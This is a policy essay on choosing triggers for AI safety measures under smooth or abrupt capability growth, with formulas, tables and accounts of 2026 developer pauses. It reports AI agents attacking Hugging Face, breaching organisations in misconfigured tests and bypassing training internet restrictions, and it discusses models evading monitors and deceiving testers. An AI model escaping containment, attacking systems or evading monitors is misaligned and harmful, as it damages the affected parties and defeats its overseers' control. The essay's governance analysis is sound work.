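| OpenAI | 20 July: OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July | OpenAI moved to contain the agents; on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training |
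| Anthropic | 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, beginning in April | On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September: an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had paused other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools |

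In the first case, OpenAI announced a training pause 29 days after its discovery, although it began containing the agents much earlier. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. In September, OpenAI began the wider pause at most five days after the incident. The comparison is approximate because the companies do not give the start date of every measure, but it suggests that OpenAI became quicker to stop after dealing with one serious incident.

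Capability tests played some part in the August pause, which Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links both to the attack and to the finding that Astra might be Critical. The September pause was more clearly a response to incidents. The Associated Press linked it to discoveries that agents had probed American government websites over the summer, while OpenAI's report cited the chatbot incident.

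These events exposed failures that a capability test alone would not measure. A model that can break into a computer system may not try to, and a developer may wrongly believe that it has isolated the model. The attack on Hugging Face happened more than three weeks before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which shows that harm can come before a formal threshold decision. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI tested too rarely, since better isolation might have prevented the attack at the same level of capability.

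Incidents are hard to dismiss, so managers may accept sacrifices after an incident that they would have resisted after a test. But if the first incident is catastrophic, it comes too late to trigger preventive measures. The 2026 incidents provided useful warning because they were limited in scale. A sudden large rise in capability would make a small incident less likely to come first.

### What developers did after October

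On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Outside assessors could make it harder for a company to overlook a trigger, provided they see the relevant models early enough.

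Two days later, OpenAI described how it was slowing development. It had paused internal training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and begun to require stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. It also monitors every internal deployment in which models use tools. It still released GPT-6.2 to customers during the autumn.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the most recent delay on 30 November. Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Neither an incident nor the crossing of a threshold preceded it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, had argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to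 catch up. The delay shows that a company can choose to stop without a binding pledge, but also that its own trigger may play no part in the decision.

Anthropic has also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research capabilities for the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. The wait addresses a weakness in rules based on public release, because using a new model internally can speed up research long before customers see it. Two weeks is enough for quick tests but not for a laboratory trial with novices, so Anthropic would still need other evidence about the most serious risks.

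Some critics want much stronger limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first. He and OpenAI's leaders now support rules that would allow further progress only with adequate safeguards.

At the start of December it was unclear whether OpenAI's training pause was over. TechCrunch had asked the company about this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI said that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it had stopped without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. If it did resume, the available announcements did not show what evidence had persuaded it that resuming was safe.

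## How to set triggers when either framing may be wrong

A trigger has to come early enough for protections to be ready by the time AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. If capability grows at a steady rate, a government can calculate where to set the trigger from that rate and the time it needs to respond. If capability may jump, that calculation fails, and the government needs protections that don't depend on a test result.

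### The trigger under smooth growth

Suppose a measured capability doubles every *d* months. Let *D* be the total delay in months between AI passing the trigger and the protections being in place, including the wait for the next test, the analysis of the result and the response. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*) during the delay, so the highest safe trigger is

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*D*/*d*)

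This example sets the danger level at a time horizon of one month of work, or about 167 hours, though nobody has shown that danger begins there. If evaluators test every three months, analysis takes one month, and the response takes eight months, the total delay is twelve months. The table compares three doubling times. Seven months is close to the average since 2019, and 89 days is METR's estimate for the period since 2024. The dates extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

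| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Trigger | AI passes the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 51 hours | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 21 hours | July 2026 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 hours | February 2026 |

AI reaches the danger level a year after each date. At the fastest pace, a government that had not started by February 2026 would finish too late.

The government in the earlier examples needs twelve months for the response alone. With the same testing and analysis, its total delay is 16 months. At the fastest pace, its trigger falls below four hours, a level Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed.

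METR can measure reliably only up to 16 hours, so only the 10-hour trigger is within its range. A government that expects slow progress would therefore need longer test tasks than one that expects fast progress. It could instead use 16 hours as its trigger, but at a doubling time of seven months it would start about a year earlier than necessary.

Measurement error lowers the trigger further. If a test might understate the true horizon by a factor of two, the government has to halve the trigger, which gives 25, 10 and 5 hours for the three doubling times. These triggers also assume a 50 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can retry easily may need only a 10 per cent chance. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the 10 per cent horizon is about 42 times the 50 per cent horizon. At that ratio, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would have a one in ten chance of completing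 a task that takes a person a month of work. The curve is probably unreliable for tasks so much longer than those METR used, but a danger level still has to specify a success rate to be precise enough to act on.

The formula also assumes a constant pace. If horizons doubled every 44 or 45 days, twice as fast as METR's recent figure, the trigger for a twelve-month delay would fall to 34 minutes. AI systems passed that level well before Claude Opus 4.5, so no useful trigger would allow for a twelve-month delay at that pace.

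### Jumps between tests

Suppose now that capability can rise by a factor of *J* between one test and the next. To avoid going from below the trigger to above the danger level in a single step, the trigger can be no higher than

danger level ÷ *J*

If the danger level is 167 hours, the trigger is 17 hours for a possible tenfold jump and 1.7 hours for a hundredfold jump. These triggers guarantee only that a test will show a warning before the danger level. To leave time for the response as well, the government has to divide the trigger by the growth factor expected during the delay. With a tenfold jump, a twelve-month delay and an 89-day doubling time, the trigger is about one hour.

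Past tests cannot put a firm upper limit on *J*. If evaluators have measured twelve steps between models, and the next step comes from the same distribution, it has a one in thirteen chance of being the largest so far, and it could exceed the previous record by any amount. Davidson gives a 6 per cent chance of a substantial discontinuity, defined as more than ten years of progress at once. Even at a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon more than 100,000-fold, so to allow for such a jump the trigger would have to be a task of about four seconds.

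If *J* has no limit, no capability trigger gives warning, because the safe trigger falls to zero and every model meets it. The government then has to require protections from the start. Tests are still useful because a developer that finds a jump can lock the model away, provided the model was secure until then.

### The cost of being early or late

A government that plans for the wrong pace will act too early or too late. Suppose it expects horizons to double every seven months and sets the trigger at 51 hours, but they double every 89 days. AI goes from the trigger to the danger level in five months, and the protections arrive seven months late. If the government instead expects horizons to double every 89 days and they double every seven months, it sets the trigger at 10 hours and the protections are ready almost 17 months early.

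If both paces are equally likely, the lower trigger is better when acting a month late does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as acting a month early. That seems very likely for a protection against theft or weapons. A jump strengthens the case for the lower trigger, because a government that waits for a smooth rise could then be late by its whole response time.

Acting too early can waste money, and it may also lead people to build the wrong protections, because they can't yet study the systems that will need them. Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers. He compares studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers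 could learn so much more from the models. His argument is strongest for alignment research and weaker for security measures such as locks on the computers that store a model, which work much the same way whatever the model can do.

### When to act on a doubtful signal

Tests rarely settle whether a danger is near, so a government needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that waiting for the next test would make the protections too late. Let *C* be the extra cost of starting now and *L* the loss that starting now would avert. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so the government should act when

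*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If starting protections now costs an extra $3 billion and would avert a loss of $300 billion, the government should act when *p*, the probability of that loss without early protections, exceeds 1 per cent.

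The rule lets a government act without deciding which view of progress is right. It might put 80 per cent on smooth progress, in which case the tests show that waiting is safe, and 20 per cent on abrupt progress, with a one in ten chance of a dangerous jump before the next test. The overall probability of a dangerous jump is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, so the government should act even though it thinks smooth progress is four times as likely. If the extra cost were $9 billion, it should wait.

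AI companies will tend to choose higher thresholds than the public would. A developer might pay the whole $3 billion cost of acting but suffer only $30 billion of the damage, so on purely financial grounds it would wait until the probability reached 10 per cent. Competition adds to the cost of acting because customers can move to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes wide agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can afford to slow down alone. These incentives are a reason for governments to set the most important triggers.

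The rule depends on the probability of an unprecedented accident, which nobody can measure. If the possible loss, *L*, includes human extinction, it can become so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. The rule is still useful for comparing protections, and those that cost little relative to the harm they prevent should start first.

### Signposts and pathways

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the United States Army to guide decisions that depend on an uncertain future. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, identify those that could fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

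For AI, the critical assumption might be that no new model will have more than ten times the time horizon of the last one tested. A signpost would be a model that far exceeds forecasts made before its training, even if it is still well below the danger level. Another would be AI taking over the parts of AI research that people still do, since that could make later jumps in capability larger. A limit on how quickly developers may use a new model to build its successor would be a shaping action, and a secure facility built in advance would be a hedge.

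Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for problems such as flood protection in the Netherlands. They identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective, then map which measures could replace it. Planners can start with a modest measure and replace it later, as long as they act early enough and have not ruled out the alternatives.

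Suppose a flood barrier works until the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, and replacing it takes 20 years. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work has to start when it has risen by 80 centimetres. If it rises twice as fast, work has to start at 60. Doubling the speed of AI progress lowers the trigger in the earlier example proportionally much further, from 10 hours to 34 minutes, because capability grows exponentially, while the sea here rises by the same amount each year. AI planners therefore have more reason than flood planners to hedge instead of relying on a carefully chosen trigger.

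The pathways method also highlights irreversible decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A developer can add restrictions to a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has released. If a jump is possible, keeping the ability to add restrictions is valuable even when tests have found no danger.

### The remedies compared

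| Remedy | If capability jumps | If capability rises smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline protections with no trigger | Already in place, but may be too weak | In place earlier than necessary |
| Limits on computation or other inputs | Work if the jump needs more of that input | Give notice before training, but may stop harmless models |
| Protections due by a date | In place if the jump comes after the date | May be early or late |
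| Acting on any one of several indicators | Works only if one moves before the jump | Acts early, with more false alarms |
| Acting only when all indicators agree | Probably too late | Few false alarms, but often late |
| Preparing the response in advance | Still late, but by less | Allows a trigger closer to the danger level |
| Resilience | Reduces harm without any warning | Reduces harm and gains time |

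### Baseline protections

A baseline protection applies to every advanced model, whatever its test results. It is the simplest way to prepare for a jump of any size, and several proposals from 2026 take this approach.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new abilities at each level of capability make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external use of the finished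 model. They would therefore help with an agent that escapes during training but would not stop criminals from misusing a released product.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. The Decoder reports that, under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the American aviation authority checks aircraft before they fly. His November outline of legislation added mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams.

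The duty to test or document has no capability trigger, so it applies even if capabilities jump. But the agency's decision to block a model still depends on the tests finding the danger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but thinks a careless company could easily game the reports. He also doubts that tests and audits will achieve much unless someone explains what happens after a bad result.

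If progress is gradual, baseline protections impose costs for years before anyone needs them. Governments can limit these costs by starting with measures that are cheap or already useful, such as securing models against theft. More expensive measures can wait for a trigger, provided there is time to put them in place.

### Limits on computation and training loss

Before training starts, developers know how much computation they plan to use. Unlike a test of a finished model, a trigger based on computation can therefore apply before a dangerous model exists. Its weakness is that better algorithms can produce a much more capable model from the same amount of computation.

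OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in data it was not trained on, and lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

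Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for crossing them is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

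A perplexity limit could help with abrupt progress because perplexity usually falls gradually during training, even if new abilities appear suddenly. A developer could check perplexity throughout a run and stop at the limit. But Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at each level, so a limit of 0.70 might be too high or too low. Perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and another drop of that size from 0.76 would cross the whole range he is worried about. He warns that smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum.

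Perplexity also misses some progress. Training a model to reason at length can greatly increase its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Developers' figures are also hard to compare because they use different data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who is unsure that it is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation alone, because more efficient use of computation seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. A limit on perplexity would therefore need to be combined with tests of specific dangerous abilities.

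### Deadlines and waiting periods

A law could require protections by a fixed date unless developers show that they are unnecessary. The requirement would apply even if no test had detected danger, so it could protect against a jump that happens after the deadline. An ordinary trigger would delay protections while the danger remained uncertain.

The date is hard to choose. In the example above, AI reaches the danger level in February 2027 at the fastest pace and October 2028 at the slowest. A February 2027 deadline covers both cases but could be 20 months early. The exemption would reduce this waste if developers could prove that they were still far below the danger level. But at the slowest pace, the time horizon in February 2027 would be about 22 hours, which is too long for METR's current tasks to measure reliably. Developers might then have to install the protections because they couldn't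 prove they were exempt, which would give them a reason to pay for better tests. Legislators could also postpone the deadline under pressure, so it should apply automatically unless they vote to change it.

A waiting period gives people a fixed amount of time after each advance. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company may lengthen the period.

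The length of the wait matters a great deal if each new model builds the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. If each generation doubled the time horizon, it could grow at most about 67-million-fold, 64-fold or 16-fold a year, respectively. Training time would slow real growth, but a 14-day wait alone would barely limit the pace. A 90-day wait would hold growth to about METR's recent trend, unless one generation more than doubled the time horizon or developers made progress with older models.

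Amodei makes a modest claim for the 14-day delay. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), he says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study it. Reece, a software developer and blogger, thinks the delay would effectively limit the recursive part of self-improvement. It would be more effective if the next model also had to wait for the results of that study.

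OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece notes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how capable it becomes. A speed limit gives more warning by lengthening the doubling time. A capability limit could prevent the danger altogether, but only if developers can tell before or during training that they are about to exceed the limit.

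### Combining several signals

A government can watch several indicators and act when any one of them passes its limit, when most do, or only when all do. Suppose it watches three, each with a 70 per cent chance of detecting a real danger in time and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year without danger. If the indicators are independent and the danger has a 5 per cent prior probability, the rules perform as follows.

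| Act when | Real danger detected | False alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one gives a signal | 97% | 27% | 16% |
| At least two do | 78% | 3% | 60% |
| All three do | 34% | 0.1% | 95% |

The number of signals the government should wait for depends on how much the response costs relative to the loss it would avert. If a protection costs a tenth of that loss, the decision rule favours acting at a 16 per cent probability, so one signal is enough. If it costs half, the government should wait for two. It can therefore increase testing and security after one signal and require a costly pause after two.

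These figures are optimistic because real indicators are not independent. Revenue, employment and productivity all depend on firms using AI, so they could all miss a dangerous system that a developer keeps to itself. Adding more economic indicators would bring more false alarms and little extra protection. An "all" rule that included employment might not trigger before such a system caused harm. For catastrophic risks, the indicators should fail for different reasons. One possible set is a direct capability test, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and incident reports.

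False alarms also make later alarms less useful. At a false-alarm rate of 27 per cent a year, the "any" rule would produce one about every four years, and officials might start to ignore alarms or raise the limits. This is another reason to link doubtful signals to measures that developers can easily reverse.

### Preparing the response in advance

Shortening the delay raises the safe trigger and makes it less sensitive to mistakes about the pace. The table gives the trigger in hours for the same danger level of 167 hours.

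| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 51 | 21 | 10 |
| 6 months | 92 | 59 | 40 |
| 3 months | 124 | 99 | 82 |

With a 24-month delay, the right trigger for slow progress is 27 times as high as the one for fast progress. With a three-month delay, it is only 1.5 times as high, so planners who disagree about the pace could still set similar triggers.

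During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the newsletter Transformer warned that waiting for a tripwire to be crossed and then legislating for another 24 months may be too late. It recommended creating a legal framework early but leaving specific thresholds out of the law, because too little was known about which capabilities to test for. Governments could also hire inspectors and draft emergency orders in advance. Some existing powers can already restrict models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

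"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, is mainly a request for this kind of preparation. Fortune quotes its statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The letter asks for an international effort to develop these tools but does not call for a stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and would go somewhat further. If the tools were ready, a government could begin a slowdown soon after a trigger. If a jump went straight past the danger level, the slowdown would still come late, but perhaps by weeks instead of a year.

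Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, shorten the testing and analysis that come before a response. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If they cut testing and analysis from four months to one, the total delay in the example would fall from twelve months to nine. At the 89-day pace, the safe trigger would rise from 10 hours to 20. The response would still take eight months, so better access alone does not solve the problem. Mowshowitz notes that companies limit evaluators' access partly to protect their intellectual property, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

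Some responses can be almost immediate. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines propose monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a training run before an agent causes harm. This can handle a sudden change in behaviour if the monitor can detect it. A more capable model may learn to avoid the monitor, so developers need to test the monitor against deliberate evasion.

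A plan prepared in advance can also fail if institutions change before anyone uses it. Forethought expects that on a path of rapid economic growth, governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and different groups may hold power by the time AI can do everything people can. A plan that depends on one agency should therefore name a replacement. For the same path, Forethought recommends developing legal and technical frameworks for AI agents of roughly human ability.

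### Resilience

Resilience means reducing the harm an AI system can do, for example by fixing software flaws or detecting new diseases sooner. It can raise the danger level, since a system that could break into poorly maintained networks may be much less dangerous once their owners have repaired them. If repairs raise the danger level fourfold, smooth progress takes two more doublings to reach it, which adds about six months if each doubling takes 89 days and 14 months if each takes seven months.

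A large jump could exceed even the higher danger level, but resilience would still limit the damage. In the decision-rule example, reducing the possible loss from $300 billion to $100 billion raises the threshold for further action from 1 to 3 per cent. The government can then wait for better evidence before taking the most expensive measures.

AI can help with this work. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or want to misuse. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's delay of its next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, and hospitals and small firms may be much slower to make repairs than an AI company.

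Resilience appeals to people on both sides of the dispute because it is useful even if AI progress is slow. For job losses, the equivalent is a safety net that expands automatically. For some dangers, though, nobody knows what adequate resilience would look like, and an AI system that can evade human control might also find ways around the defences.

### A conditional treaty

Some campaigners have proposed an international if-then commitment called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders when AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened. Developers could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 per cent a year, which the campaigners compare with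 the standard for nuclear reactors.

The treaty would address the fear that careful countries will fall behind careless ones. Negotiating it before the danger is clear would also shorten the response by years. But "too close" is still a trigger, and the institutes would have the same problem measuring the distance to the danger level. If capability jumped, they might decide only after it had happened. One critic asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there.

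A limit of 0.002 per cent is one chance in 50,000. To show by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is this low, a developer would need about 150,000 years of failure-free operation, added up across independent systems. Running thousands of copies of the same model would not provide that evidence, because they could all fail for the same reason. Developers would have to rely on a safety case whose reasoning may be wrong. A regulator that applied the limit strictly might therefore halt advanced training as soon as the treaty took effect, and the limit would then resemble a ban until someone found a way to prove safety.

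Verifying a halt would also be hard, because countries would need to detect secret training runs. A treaty could start with notification and inspection of large computing centres. These measures would be useful before any halt and would allow one to start sooner if it became necessary.

### Thresholds that change

All these triggers can fail if people reinterpret the threshold when AI reaches it. Some critics of AI companies therefore propose retroactive if-then commitments, under which developers would act as though they had made the promises a careful person would have made several years ago. In 2020, for example, such a person might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. The critics argue that models have now done these things, or come close, so development should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable protections and developers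 put them in place.

The argument is a useful check on gradual changes in standards. A result that would have alarmed researchers in 2020 may seem ordinary in 2026 because they have seen many like it, even if nobody has solved the problem. When people dispute whether a model has quite met a condition, the argument's supporters also reply that potential danger is enough reason to act, which is consistent with the decision rule.

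However, nobody made these commitments, and critics with hindsight can choose conditions they know AI has met. People in 2020 might also have chosen poor signs of danger. When a model deceives a tester in an artificial scenario, that is evidence of a problem, but the model may be unable to cause serious harm. The retroactive argument is therefore a good reason to review old warning signs and explain any decision not to act on them, but it does not by itself establish that every such sign should have triggered a pause.

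Developers can guard against reinterpretation more directly by publicly committing to the test, the passing score and the required response before they train a model. Any later change would apply only to models whose training had not yet started. An outside body could approve exceptions, and the original threshold would stay in force until it decided. Developers could still correct a bad test, but only before they knew which result would suit them.
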